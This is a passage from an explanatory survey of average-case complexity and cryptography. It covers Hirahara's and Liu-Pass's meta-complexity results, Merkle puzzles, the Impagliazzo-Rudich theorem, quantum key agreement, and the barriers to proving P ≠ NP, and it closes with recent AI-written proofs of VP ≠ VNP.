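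Hirahara showed that if NP is easy on average, an efficient algorithm can approximate this complexity for every string. Suppose a solver labels most random strings "incompressible" and never makes a mistake, though it sometimes gives no answer. To test x, the algorithm uses random bits to scramble x into many strings, each k bits longer than the random bits used to make it. If x has a program much shorter than k bits, every scrambled string is compressible, so the solver never labels one "incompressible". If x has no program of about k bits, even with polynomially more time, the solver must label many scrambled strings "incompressible". Otherwise, its different behaviour on scrambled and random strings would let an algorithm reconstruct x from about k bits of advice, which would amount to a short program for x. That program runs the solver, so it is fast only if the solver is fast. The proof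 therefore doesn't work for an arbitrary black box, and the earlier obstacles don't apply.

*Average-Case Hardness of NP from Exponential Worst-Case Hardness Assumptions* (Hirahara, 2021) extended the approach to whole classes of problems. It proved that NP is hard on average if some problem in UP takes more than 2^(O(n/log n)) time, where UP contains the NP problems whose solutions are always unique. If the hard problem is in NP but not UP, the result rules out only average-case algorithms whose running time is easy to predict for each instance.

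The bound comes from an averaging argument. If NP is easy enough on average, Hirahara's algorithm can solve an instance x in time about 2^D, where D is the number of bits by which the shortest program for x shrinks when its time limit rises from t to some polynomial p(t). The argument uses a series of time limits, each obtained by applying p to the last. An n-bit string has a program of about n bits at the first limit, so I increases can shorten it by at most about n bits in total, and at least one of them shortens it by at most about n/I bits. For a 1,000-bit string and ten increases, that is about 100 bits. More increases would make D smaller, but the time limits grow so quickly that the algorithm can use only about log n of them. The resulting running time is 2^(O(n/log n)).

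In October 2026, AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which concerns 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a list of conditions on at most three true-or-false variables each. The refutation does not affect Hirahara's theorems, because 3-SAT was never a candidate for the hard problem they require. Hirahara measures the input length n in bits, and a formula with m conditions takes about m log m bits to write down, so trying every assignment takes only 2^(O(n/log n)) time. His suggested candidates include finding the smallest circuit of a restricted type that computes a given function.

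One later theorem did lose its premise. In *Average-case Hardness of NP and PH from Worst-case Fine-grained Assumptions*, Chen, Hirahara and Vafa (2021) used ETH to show a much milder form of average-case hardness. For problems whose solutions can be checked in linear time, they ruled out average-case algorithms that run in time n^(1+ε), for some small ε, and have predictable running times. They also proved a similar result, which rules out only algorithms very close to linear time, from the assumption that some such problem takes more than 2^(O(√(n log n))) time. This assumption would follow from the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) recommend as a replacement for ETH in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*. The hypothesis states that satisfiability on inputs of length L can't be solved in time 2^(L^(1−ε)) for any constant ε > 0. The new algorithms are too slow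 to contradict it.

*The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2026) identifies what is still needed to rule out Heuristica for the polynomial hierarchy, a necessary step towards ruling it out for NP. It considers programs that may call a subroutine for problems in the hierarchy. If the hierarchy is easy on average, an efficient algorithm can distinguish strings that have a short program running in t steps from strings that have none even with polynomially more time, such as t² steps. Ruling out this version of Heuristica is equivalent to showing that such an algorithm yields one that still works when the longer time limit is only t plus a polynomial in the string's length. The paper also proves that any such argument must use techniques that fail when every computer is given an arbitrary extra subroutine, which excludes many standard techniques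 in complexity theory.

### A problem equivalent to one-way functions

Liu and Pass showed in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020) that the boundary between Pessiland and Minicrypt depends on a single natural problem, computing time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity (Kᵗ). One-way functions exist if and only if Kᵗ is mildly hard on average, meaning that there is a fixed polynomial p such that every efficient algorithm for computing Kᵗ fails on at least a 1/p(n) fraction of n-bit strings. Levin had already constructed an artificial function that is one-way if any function is.

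In one direction, Liu and Pass build a function from Kᵗ. The function takes a number ℓ and a string of bits, runs the first ℓ bits as a program for t steps, and outputs ℓ together with whatever the program prints. Anyone who can invert it can find the complexity of a string z by searching for a program of length 1 that prints z, then one of length 2, and so on until they find one. The inverter might fail on some outputs, but if it rarely fails on the function's outputs, it also rarely fails on random strings. This is because every n-bit string z has a program of at most about n bits, so the function produces z almost as often as a uniform random choice would.

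The other direction starts from a pseudorandom generator. Its outputs have short programs, made up of the seed and the generator's code, while random strings usually don't. An algorithm for Kᵗ could therefore distinguish the two. But an algorithm that works only on most strings might fail on exactly the generator's outputs, because these are rare. Liu and Pass avoid this by building a generator that adds only a few bits and loses very little of the seed's randomness, so its outputs are common enough for the algorithm to get many of them right.

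The results of Hirahara and of Liu and Pass don't combine into a proof that worst-case hardness gives one-way functions. Hirahara's 2018 result gives hardness only against algorithms that never make mistakes, while Liu and Pass need hardness against algorithms that may sometimes be wrong. The difference can be large. A random 3-SAT formula with n variables and 1,000n clauses almost never has a solution, so an algorithm that always answers "no" is nearly always right, but nobody knows an efficient algorithm that handles most of these formulas and never makes a mistake.

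In *On One-way Functions from NP-Complete Problems*, Liu and Pass (2021) found a related NP-complete problem that is also hard on average if and only if one-way functions exist. In that problem, the program receives a second string as input. Proving that P ≠ NP implies this problem is hard on average would rule out both Heuristica and Pessiland.

### Obfustopia and quantum cryptography

Researchers later added a world beyond Cryptomania called Obfustopia, in which one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation both exist. An obfuscator rewrites a program to make it hard to understand without changing what it does. Indistinguishability means that if two programs of the same size compute the same function, no efficient algorithm can tell which one was obfuscated. Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai constructed such an obfuscator in 2021 from four fairly well-studied assumptions.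 One of them, about elliptic curves, would fail against an attacker with a large quantum computer.

Ilango and Lombardi describe obfuscation as a general tool for turning worst-case hardness into average-case hardness. Ilan Komargodski and colleagues show how this works. Let f(r) be the obfuscation, using random bits r, of a program that always outputs 0, and suppose an algorithm can invert f. To test whether a formula has a solution, we obfuscate the program that outputs 1 when its input satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise, then run the inverter on the result. If the formula has no solution, this program also always outputs 0, so the inverter can't distinguish its obfuscation from an output of f and still succeeds. If a solution exists, the obfuscated program sometimes outputs 1, so it isn't an output of f and the inverter must fail. The inverter therefore solves satisfiability in the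 worst case. So if obfuscation exists and NP is hard in the worst case, one-way functions exist. Public-key encryption then follows, because a public key can be an obfuscated encryption program with a secret key hidden inside it.

Quantum cryptography might be possible even in Algorithmica. It could use pseudorandom quantum states, which are easy to prepare but hard to distinguish from random ones. In 2021 William Kretschmer constructed an oracle, an imaginary subroutine available to everyone, with which these states exist even though quantum computers can solve every problem in QMA, a quantum counterpart of NP. An attacker can't simply pass such a state to an algorithm for QMA problems, because those algorithms take strings of bits as input. In 2022 other researchers showed that pseudorandom states are enough for some cryptographic tasks, including commitments, the digital equivalent of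 a sealed envelope.

In 2025 Kretschmer, Luowen Qian and Avishay Tal found an oracle with which P = NP but public-key encryption is still possible for people with quantum computers. Their construction uses a function that only a quantum computer can evaluate. Checking a guessed input also needs a quantum computer, so the questions in the bit-by-bit attack are no longer in NP. These results show that proving that quantum cryptography is impossible if P = NP would require techniques that fail with some oracles, but they don't show that such cryptography exists in the real world.

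### Which discoveries would settle the question

A discovery can rule out some of Impagliazzo's worlds, though it can't change which one we live in. *Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2006) surveys results showing that if a certain artificial NP problem is easy on uniformly random inputs, then all of NP is easy on average. The table treats efficient randomised algorithms as equivalent to deterministic ones.

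| Discovery | Worlds still possible |
|---|---|
| A fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem | Algorithmica |
| A proof that P ≠ NP | All except Algorithmica |
| A fast average-case algorithm for the artificial problem | Algorithmica, Heuristica |
| A fast algorithm for Kᵗ that works on nearly all strings | Algorithmica, Heuristica, Pessiland |
| A proof that some function is one-way | Minicrypt, Cryptomania |
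| A general method of breaking every public key exchange | All except Cryptomania |
| A proof that some public key exchange is secure | Cryptomania |
| A proof that indistinguishability obfuscation exists | Algorithmica, Cryptomania (as Obfustopia) |

A fast factoring algorithm is not in the table because it would leave all five worlds possible. It would break RSA, but key exchanges based on lattices or codes might still be secure.

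## Why one-way functions may not be enough for public-key encryption

One-way functions provide everything in Minicrypt, including secret-key encryption and signatures. It was still an open question in October 2026 whether they also give public-key encryption, and so put us in Cryptomania, according to *Quantum Cryptomania with Classical Communication without One-Way Functions* (Barhoush and Behera, 2026). The main evidence that they don't is a theorem about black-box constructions, which are nearly all the constructions cryptographers know.

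A black-box construction uses a one-way function f only by giving it inputs and reading its outputs, without looking at its code. The security proof treats the attacker the same way. It runs any attacker that breaks the scheme and uses the answers to invert f. Lamport's signatures are an example, because their security proof turns any forger into an inverter, regardless of how the forger works. Such a construction works with every one-way function, including ones that nobody has discovered yet.

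### Merkle's puzzles

In 1974, Ralph Merkle proposed a way for strangers to agree on a secret key, for a course project at Berkeley, but the instructor rejected it (Barak and Mahmoody 2008, *Merkle's Key Agreement Protocol is Optimal*). Merkle's published version, *Secure Communications Over Insecure Channels* (1978), uses puzzles, which are messages encrypted with deliberately short keys. Alice makes N puzzles, each taking up to about N trials to solve, and sends them all to Bob. Each puzzle contains a random identification number, a long secret key, and a publicly known constant so that the solver can recognize a successful trial. Bob picks a puzzle at random, solves it and announces its identification number, and Alice looks up the matching key. An eavesdropper hears the number but can't tell which puzzle it came from, so on average she has to solve half of them.

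Suppose Alice makes 2³⁰ puzzles, about a billion, with 30-bit keys. Finding a 30-bit key takes 2²⁹ trials on average, so at a billion trials per second Bob solves his puzzle in about half a second. The eavesdropper needs about 2²⁹ × 2²⁹ = 2⁵⁸ trials, which would take nine years at the same speed, or just over three days with a thousand machines. For 128 bits of security, Alice would have to make about 2⁶⁵ puzzles, far more than anyone could make. Even a billion puzzles take up about 50 gigabytes if each has three 128-bit parts. *On the Communication Complexity of Key-Agreement Protocols* (2021) concludes that the scheme is probably impractical for this reason.

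In Merkle's scheme, the eavesdropper's work grows as the square of the honest parties' work. Merkle wanted an exponential gap and saw no reason it should be impossible. Diffie–Hellman and RSA soon offered much larger gaps, but they rely on particular algebraic problems, while Merkle's scheme can use any strong cipher.

### The Impagliazzo–Rudich theorem

In *Limits on the Provable Consequences of One-way Permutations* (1990), Impagliazzo and Rudich showed that black-box techniques can't achieve the gap Merkle wanted. They replaced the one-way function with a random oracle, an imaginary box that anyone can query. It returns a random string for each new input and the same string whenever that input is repeated. Finding an input that gives a particular output takes an exponential number of queries, so a random oracle is provably one-way. A black-box construction has to work with every one-way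 function, so it has to work with a random oracle.

They then considered an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power who can make only a limited number of queries to the oracle. If there were no oracle, she could break any key agreement. She would consider every set of random choices Alice could have made that fits the conversation, pick one at random, and compute the key Alice would have obtained from it. Bob knows nothing about Alice's choices beyond what the conversation reveals, so the eavesdropper's key matches Bob's exactly as often as Alice's does.

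The oracle gives Alice and Bob a way to share information that the conversation doesn't reveal, because they may both have queried the same input. The eavesdropper therefore tries to learn every query they share. We can assume that the key is one of these, since both parties can query it as their last step. Suppose that the protocol has n rounds, and that in each round one party makes one query and sends a message. After each message, the eavesdropper does the following:

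1. She imagines a random run of the sender's program that fits the conversation and the oracle answers she already knows, and makes up any other answers it needs.
2. She sends every query from the imagined run to the real oracle and records the true answers.
3. She repeats these steps about n log n times, up to a constant factor.

Suppose Alice is about to make a query, and the probability that Bob has already made it is at least 1/(10n). The query should appear in at least one in 10n of the simulated runs of Bob, so after 1,000n log n runs the eavesdropper has almost certainly asked it. She can miss a shared query that was less likely than this, but over n rounds the total chance of such a miss is at most about 1/10, and more simulations reduce it.

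Merkle's 1974 version illustrates the attack. Alice and Bob each choose 10n random numbers between 1 and n² and send each other the oracle's outputs on them. They almost certainly have a number in common, which they recognise from the matching outputs and use as the key. The eavesdropper can't invert the outputs, so each simulated Alice gives her up to 10n new guesses to try. After n simulations she has tried nearly all n² possible inputs and almost certainly knows the key.

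In general, the eavesdropper runs about n log n simulations in each of n rounds, and each simulation involves up to n queries, so the attack takes about n³ log n queries. If the parties make several queries per message, the eavesdropper must first rewrite the protocol in the one-query form. This can square the number of rounds, which raises the total to n⁶ log n queries.

This argument assumes that once the eavesdropper knows all the shared queries, Alice knows no more about Bob than the eavesdropper does. Barak and Mahmoody give a counterexample. Alice chooses a key that is either all zeros or all ones and sends Bob the oracle's output on it. Bob queries the string of all ones. If Alice chose all zeros, they have no query in common, but Bob still learns the key because his output differs from the one she sent. Impagliazzo and Rudich dealt with such dependence between Alice and Bob by running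 more simulations.

Barak and Mahmoody reduced the number of queries the eavesdropper needs to about n². Their eavesdropper considers possible runs of Alice and Bob together and makes only the queries that either of them has made with probability at least about 1/(100n). Alice and Bob make at most 2n queries between them, so at most 200n² inputs can reach this threshold at any one time. The harder part of the proof shows that the eavesdropper's total stays near n² as the probabilities change, and that the remaining dependence between Alice and Bob is too weak to protect the key.

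This bound matches Merkle's scheme up to a constant factor, so his quadratic gap is the best possible with a random oracle. The older attack did not rule out a protocol that takes 10⁹ operations to run and 10⁵⁴ to break, which would be secure enough for most practical purposes. The newer attack needs only about 10¹⁸ operations to break a protocol that takes 10⁹ to run, ignoring constant factors.

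### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows only that a construction of public-key encryption from one-way functions has to use the function's code, not that such a construction is impossible. As Garg, Hajiabadi and colleagues explained in 2018, proving it impossible would require first proving that one-way functions exist, which implies P ≠ NP, and then breaking every public-key system. Impagliazzo and Rudich also showed that, if P = NP, the eavesdropper can do all her sampling efficiently. A security proof for a scheme that treats f as a black box would therefore have to prove P ≠ NP, even if the proof used the attacker's code.

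Cryptographers know few techniques that use a one-way function's code. Impagliazzo and Rudich knew of one general example, an identification scheme in which a user publishes f(x) and later proves that she knows x without revealing it. Her proof is about a circuit that computes f, so access to f's outputs alone is not enough to construct the proof.

A more powerful technique is Andrew Yao's garbled circuits. Alice scrambles a circuit and creates two random labels for each input wire, one for 0 and one for 1. Anyone with the scrambled circuit and one label per input wire can compute the circuit's output on the input those labels represent, but learns nothing else. One-way functions are enough to do this. If the scrambled circuit computes f, the construction uses f's code.

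New techniques can get around black-box separations, and garbled circuits have already done so in a comparable case, identity-based encryption, which lets a sender use the recipient's name as a public key. Earlier theorems had ruled out certain black-box constructions of it, but in 2017 Nico Döttling and Sanjam Garg built it from garbled circuits and the computational Diffie–Hellman assumption.

Garg and colleagues showed that this technique does not give public-key encryption from one-way functions alone. They considered a world with a random oracle and an ideal method of garbling circuits that call it. In this world, they could rewrite any public-key scheme so that it never evaluates a garbled circuit, partly by attaching hints to the public key. The rewritten scheme uses only random functions, so the Impagliazzo–Rudich attack breaks it. The attack may take exponential time, but only the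 number of oracle queries matters here. The result also covers proofs like the one in the identification scheme. It does not cover garbled circuits that garble other circuits, or undiscovered techniques.

### Why structure is a risk

All known public-key schemes need assumptions with "rich structure", as Garg and colleagues put it. In Diffie–Hellman, the structure is the identity (gᵃ)ᵇ = (gᵇ)ᵃ, which lets Alice and Bob compute the same number in different ways. The designer of a secret-key cipher can keep mixing bits until no simple pattern is left, because both users hold the same key. A public-key designer has to preserve some relation between the public and secret keys, and attackers can try to exploit it. Shamir attacked the Merkle–Hellman knapsack through the same multiplication that let the receiver decrypt. Shor's quantum algorithm exploits the repeating pattern in the powers of a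 number modulo n, which RSA decryption also relies on.

Few problems have the structure public-key encryption needs and have survived serious attack. The main ones are factoring, discrete logarithms, lattice problems and decoding problems. Some schemes, such as those based on structured lattices, add more structure to make keys smaller, which may give attackers more to exploit. According to *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (Ben-Sasson, 2026), an algorithm Anthropic announced in November 2026 could in theory solve some of the problems meant to withstand quantum computers.

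Barak and Mahmoody suggest that people might turn to protocols like Merkle's if the algebraic schemes were broken. The quadratic gap in these protocols becomes more useful as computers improve, because honest users who can do ten times more work force the attacker to do a hundred times more.

The claim that public-key encryption needs structure rests only on the known schemes, and nobody has shown exactly what structure is necessary. One candidate is a hard problem in both NP and co-NP, such as factoring phrased as a yes-or-no question. However, black-box techniques cannot derive such a problem from public-key encryption in general, so a scheme without this kind of structure may be possible.

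### What quantum computers and quantum messages change

Grover's algorithm lets a quantum computer search N possibilities with about √N queries. Merkle's 1974 scheme hides its key among n² inputs, so a quantum eavesdropper needs only about n queries, no more than the honest parties make. *Classical Key Agreement with Near-Quadratic Quantum Security* (Bouaziz-Ermann, November 2026) describes a scheme that restores nearly the whole quadratic gap between the honest parties' queries and the eavesdropper's, without giving the honest parties quantum computers. ChatGPT proposed the construction after finding flaws in a series of attempted attacks.

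In this protocol, Alice chooses N random labels and hides each bit of each label in a block of N numbers, which Bob can read by querying the oracle. A block for the bit 0 is random. In a block for the bit 1, a few of the numbers add up to zero. Alice can arrange this with a few queries because she chooses the positions, but Bob has to read the whole block to detect it. He decodes a few labels and announces their sum. Alice searches her list for the set of labels that gives this sum, and they use that set as the key. The eavesdropper has to discover both the hidden bits and the set, which takes nearly N² quantum queries. Alice and Bob make only slightly more than N queries, but their searches take a lot of computation. In a version that is fast to run, the eavesdropper is only guaranteed to need about N^(4/3) queries.

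Quantum computers do not seem to help the honest parties get around the Impagliazzo–Rudich theorem if all their messages are still classical. *Impossibility of Perfectly Complete Many-Round Key Agreement in the QROM* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves this for protocols in which the parties always agree on a key. If they make q queries in total, an eavesdropper can find the key with about q⁵ classical queries. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra found the proof in a single conversation.

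Given the conversation, the proof assigns a polynomial to each possible key. The polynomial's variables are the oracle's answers, its degree is at most d = 2q, and its value is the probability that the parties have this conversation and agree on this key. The parties never disagree on the key, so no two of these polynomials can be nonzero for the same oracle. Each polynomial that isn't always zero is nonzero for at least 1/2ᵈ of all oracles, so there are at most 2ᵈ possible keys. The eavesdropper splits the list of possible keys in half, uses about d⁴ queries to find out which half contains the key, and repeats this up to d times.

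*Towards the Impossibility of Imperfectly Complete Key Agreement in the QROM* (Kitagawa, Nishimaki and colleagues, 2026) extended the impossibility result to some protocols in which the parties occasionally end up with different keys. For example, its attack works if one party makes only classical queries and the number of rounds is constant. The case in which both parties make unrestricted quantum queries is open.

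Quantum messages make a larger difference. They allow quantum key distribution, which needs no hardness assumption if the users can authenticate their messages. *Cryptomania v.s. Minicrypt in a Quantum World* (Li, Li et al., 2025) notes that one-way functions are also enough for a form of public-key encryption if the public keys are quantum states. These keys are much less convenient than classical ones, because a website would generally have to send a separate quantum state to each user instead of publishing one key for everyone to copy. With classical keys, black-box constructions from one-way functions are again impossible, at least if decryption never fails.

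For users with quantum computers, one-way functions may not even be necessary. Barhoush and Behera constructed an oracle relative to which public-key encryption with classical keys and messages exists, but one-way functions don't, even ones that only a quantum computer can evaluate. Their construction relies on key generation and encryption being allowed to give different outputs for the same input, which a function can't do. A classical program can always be turned into a function by making its randomness part of its input, but the randomness of a quantum measurement can't be made an input in this way.

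## Why nobody has proved that a cipher is hard to break

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, so everything cryptographers build from them rests on an assumption. Refuting a hardness assumption takes only one algorithm. Someone with a fast factoring method can demonstrate it on a number a sceptic chooses, without explaining the method or proving that it always works. To prove the assumption, a mathematician has to show that every possible algorithm fails, including those nobody has thought of. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), notes that a proof of P ≠ NP would have to rule out every neural network, whatever its weights.

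A proof that factoring is hard would have to rule out every possible fast program, and Leonid Levin's universal search, from 1973, combines all programs into one. To factor a number N, it runs every possible program side by side, giving longer programs a smaller share of the time, and multiplies pairs of the numbers they print until a product equals N. If any program factors quickly, universal search does too, within a constant multiple of that program's running time. For a program 1,000 bits long, the constant is about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ or more, so the method is useless in practice. But a proof that factoring takes more than polynomial time would have to show that this one short program is slow, and its behaviour depends on all the others.

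Complexity theorists often study circuits instead of programs. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which computes a simple function of two bits, such as AND. A polynomial-time program gives a polynomial-size circuit for each input length, so a problem is outside P if the circuits it needs grow faster than any polynomial. Most functions need large circuits. For example, there are 2^1,048,576 functions that turn 20 bits into one bit, but at most about 2^306,000 circuits with 10,000 gates, so almost every such function needs more than 10,000 gates. This counting argument, which goes back to Shannon, shows that hard functions exist but does not identify one.

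Until recently, the best lower bounds on the number of gates needed to compute specific functions in NP were small multiples of the input length n. Norbert Blum proved a bound of about 3n in 1984, and later papers raised it to 3.1n and then about 4n, which is 80 gates for a 20-bit function. For one encoding of 3-SAT, *A (17/7 − o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* (2026) gives only about 2.4n.

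The first bound to grow faster than n appeared in November 2026, in an AI-written OpenAI paper about matrix multiplication. The bound is n times a power of log n, for the problem of deciding whether all the items in a list are different. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not point it out and that two outside researchers, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, noticed it. OpenAI's Lean code covered a related kind of network, and *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) added a computer-checked translation to ordinary circuits. A cipher's security needs bounds that grow exponentially, or at least faster than any polynomial.

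Proving that a cipher with a short key is secure would also prove P ≠ NP. But P ≠ NP alone would not give us a one-way function, because NP problems could still be easy on average (a world called Heuristica), or hard on average without one-way functions existing (Pessiland). Nobody has proved even P ≠ NP, and three theorems help explain why.

### Relativization

Diagonalization is a general way to construct a problem that no algorithm on a given list can solve. Suppose the list contains every program that runs within some time limit. The problem's correct answer differs from the first program's answer on input 1, from the second's on input 2, and so on. A program with more time can solve the problem by simulating program i on input i and reversing its answer. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns used this method in 1965 to show that computers can solve more problems with more time, which is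 how we know that some problems lie outside P.

The method runs programs without looking inside them, so it still works if they can all call the same oracle. Complexity theorists say that such an argument relativizes. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay showed that relativizing arguments cannot settle P versus NP. They constructed an oracle A with which P = NP and an oracle B with which P ≠ NP. A relativizing proof of P ≠ NP would also hold with A, where P ≠ NP is false.

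A can be a subroutine that solves any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. That is enough memory to try every possible solution to an NP problem in turn, and to compute A's answers whenever checking a solution involves calling A. One call to A therefore solves the NP problem.

B is a set of strings, and programs can query whether a given string is in it. The problem that separates P from NP is whether B contains any string of length n. This problem is in NP because one query is enough to check a proposed string. Suppose a program makes at most n³ queries. We run it on a length such as 20 and answer "no" to every query. It can check only 8,000 of the 1,048,576 strings of that length, so we can still make its final answer wrong. If it outputs "yes", we put no 20-bit strings in B, and if it outputs "no", we add one that it didn't check. We then do the same for the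 next program, at a length large enough not to change the earlier answers.

The barrier also applies directly to ciphers. The random oracle of Impagliazzo and Rudich is itself one-way, but no one-way function exists when everyone has access to A. A proof that some real function is one-way must therefore use a fact about computation that fails when everyone has that access.

### Natural proofs

Circuits seemed to offer a way around relativization, because a proof can examine how the gates work. In the 1980s researchers proved exponential lower bounds for several weak kinds of circuit. In *State of circuit lower bounds now slightly less humiliating*, Aaronson mentions the bounds that Alexander Razborov and Roman Smolensky proved for constant-depth circuits with AND, OR, NOT and gates that count modulo a prime. Nobody could extend the methods to general circuits, and in 1994 Razborov and Steven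 Rudich explained why in *Natural Proofs*.

They noticed that these proofs all find some property that the hard function has and easy functions lack. Write a function on n bits as its truth table, the list of its 2ⁿ outputs. A proof is natural if its property is:

- **constructive**, meaning that an algorithm can test for the property in time polynomial in the length of the truth table;
- **large**, meaning that at least a fraction 1/2^(O(n)) of all functions on n bits have it; and
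- **useful**, meaning that no function with polynomial-size circuits has it.

One example of the pattern is the proof that constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates need more than polynomial size to compute parity, which is whether the number of 1s in the input is odd. Fixing most of the input bits at random usually makes a small circuit of this kind constant, but parity still varies as long as any bit is free. The property is that the function stays non-constant however we fix that many bits. Nearly all functions have this property, and it is easy to test from the truth table because each bit is 0, 1 or free, which gives only 3ⁿ cases. Here the property is "useful" against constant-depth circuits, not general ones.

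Largeness is difficult to avoid if the property is based on a measure of complexity. Suppose f needs at least S gates, and let g be any other function. Adding g to f + g, bit by bit with 1 + 1 = 0, gives f. If g and f + g both had circuits with fewer than about S/2 gates, we could combine them into a circuit for f with fewer than S gates. So at least one function in each such pair needs about S/2 gates or more, and therefore at least half of all functions do. Razborov and Rudich proved a similar result for a general class of complexity measures.

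They then showed that a natural proof against general circuits would break pseudorandom functions, which are keyed functions whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali had built these from a pseudorandom generator that doubles the length of its seed. The function starts with the key as its seed. For each bit of the input, it runs the generator on the current seed and keeps the left half of the result for a 0 or the right half for a 1. The half it keeps becomes the next seed. After the last input bit, the function outputs the first bit of the final seed.

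Each of these functions has a small circuit, so none has the natural property, but a random function has it with noticeable probability. An attacker can therefore write out a function's truth table and test for the property. Suppose that breaking the function with an m-bit key should take 2^√m steps, which is 2¹⁰⁰ for a 10,000-bit key. The attacker varies only m^(1/4) input bits, which is 10 here, and sets any others to 0. The circuit's size is polynomial in m and therefore also in m^(1/4), so the restricted function still lacks the property. Its truth table has 1,024 entries, so a test that takes cubic time needs only about 2³⁰ steps.

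If strong pseudorandom functions exist, no natural proof can show that a problem needs more than polynomial-size circuits. The security that cryptographers want to prove would therefore rule out the most familiar way of proving it. Razborov and Rudich also proved, without any unproven assumption, that no natural proof can show that discrete logarithms require exponential-size circuits. Such a proof would yield a test that breaks pseudorandom functions based on discrete logarithms, and that test would give circuits for discrete logarithms smaller than the proof allows.

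A proof can avoid the natural proofs barrier by using a property that is hard to test or that very few functions have. Most functions have no small circuit, for example, but nobody knows a fast test for this. Diagonalization can take the second route because it can produce a single unusual function. In 2010, Williams combined diagonalization with an algorithm to prove that some problems in NEXP, the exponential-time counterpart of NP, have no small constant-depth circuits, even with gates that count modulo any fixed number. His algorithm checks whether any input makes such a circuit output 1, and it is slightly faster than trying every input. If all of NEXP had these small circuits, the algorithm would speed up some computations by more than diagonalization allows.

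The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 does not remove this barrier. Razborov and Rudich assumed that some pseudorandom functions take about 2^(m^ε) steps to break, for some ε > 0. The refutation provides algorithms that solve 3-SAT with n variables in 2^(o(n)) steps. A running time of 2^√n fits both descriptions. Translating a cipher into 3-SAT also adds roughly one variable per gate. If a function with a 100-bit key had 10,000 gates, an algorithm that took 2^(n/log₂ n) steps would need about 2⁷⁵³ steps, far more than the 2¹⁰⁰ needed to try every key.

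Zhou (2026), in *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors*, makes a similar point about the Weak ETH, the conjecture that no deterministic algorithm solves 3-SAT in about 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε > 0. An algorithm that takes 2^(o(n)) steps does not necessarily refute this conjecture. The natural-proofs barrier could still hold if the Weak ETH were false, because it needs hardness only for some ε, which may be very small.

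### Algebrization

By 1990 complexity theorists had a technique that does not relativize, called arithmetization. It replaces logical operations with arithmetic, so that "x and y" becomes xy and "not x" becomes 1 − x. The resulting polynomial agrees with the logical formula when x and y are 0 or 1, but it is also defined for other values, such as x = 5 and y = 7. Shamir used this to show that an untrusted prover can convince a sceptic of the answer to any problem solvable with polynomial memory. The sceptic checks the prover's claims about a polynomial at random points, where a false claim is very likely to fail. Arithmetization does not relativize because it needs a formula to convert, and an oracle gives answers without providing a formula.

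Aaronson and Avi Wigderson showed in *Algebrization* (2008) that combining arithmetization with diagonalization is still not enough to settle whether P equals NP. They gave programs access to an extended oracle, a low-degree polynomial that agrees with the original oracle on all inputs of 0s and 1s. Known results that rely on arithmetization, including Shamir's, still hold with extended oracles, but P equals NP with some of these oracles and not with others.

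To get P = NP, they could reuse an oracle for problems solvable with polynomial memory, because a computer can also evaluate its extension in polynomial memory. To separate the two classes, they had to hide a string from programs that can evaluate polynomials. Suppose again that the strings have 20 bits, and that a program evaluates the extension at 8,000 points and always receives 0. A polynomial in 20 variables with no squares or higher powers has 1,048,576 coefficients, and the answers impose only 8,000 linear equations on them. So some nonzero polynomial of this kind is 0 at all 8,000 points, and it must be nonzero at some string w of 0s and 1s. Multiplying it by a polynomial that is 1 at w and 0 at every other 20-bit string, then rescaling, gives an extension of an oracle that contains only w. This extension is also 0 at all 8,000 points, so the program can't distinguish it from the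 extension of an empty oracle.

These barriers mainly obstruct proofs of hardness. The oracle B also rules out a relativizing proof that P = NP, but none of the three theorems obstructs someone looking for a factoring algorithm, who can use everything known about whole numbers.

### The proofs of VP ≠ VNP

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate AI-written proofs of an algebraic version of P ≠ NP. Leslie Valiant had proposed this version in 1979 as a possibly easier problem. It concerns the permanent and the determinant of a square table of numbers. To calculate the permanent, you choose one number from each row without repeating a column, multiply the chosen numbers, and add up the products for every possible choice. The determinant is calculated the same way, except that half of the products are subtracted. For the table with rows 1, 2 and 3, 4, the permanent is 1 ×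 4 + 2 × 3 = 10 and the determinant is 1 × 4 − 2 × 3 = −2.

The signs make a large difference because they allow cancellations that simplify the calculation. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) estimates that a 30 × 30 determinant takes about 810,000 operations, while a standard method for the permanent takes about 970 billion.

An algebraic circuit combines variables and constants by addition and multiplication. VP contains the families of polynomials that have polynomial degree and polynomial-size algebraic circuits, such as the determinant. VNP also allows a sum over exponentially many settings of extra 0-or-1 variables. The permanent is the hardest member of VNP except in number systems where 1 + 1 = 0. In those systems, adding and subtracting are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant.

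Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent of an n × n table needs circuits of size at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) for some constant c > 0, and OpenAI's proof gives the same bound with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Anthropic's bound equals n to the power c(log n)^(1/3), which eventually exceeds every polynomial, but very slowly. With c = 1 and logarithms to base 2, it reaches n³ at n = 2²⁷ and n¹⁰ at n = 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The best known circuits for the permanent have size about 2ⁿ. Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, reports that Anthropic's paper is 70 pages long and its Lean proof about 73,000 lines. OpenAI also published a Lean proof, and miho (2026), in *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, reports that Anthropic's passed three independent proof checkers.

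Fortnow explains that Anthropic's proof uses a variant of Volker Strassen's asymptotic spectrum, a theory for comparing the computational complexity of large multidimensional arrays. The proof handles one case with an argument about rank and the other with diagonalization.

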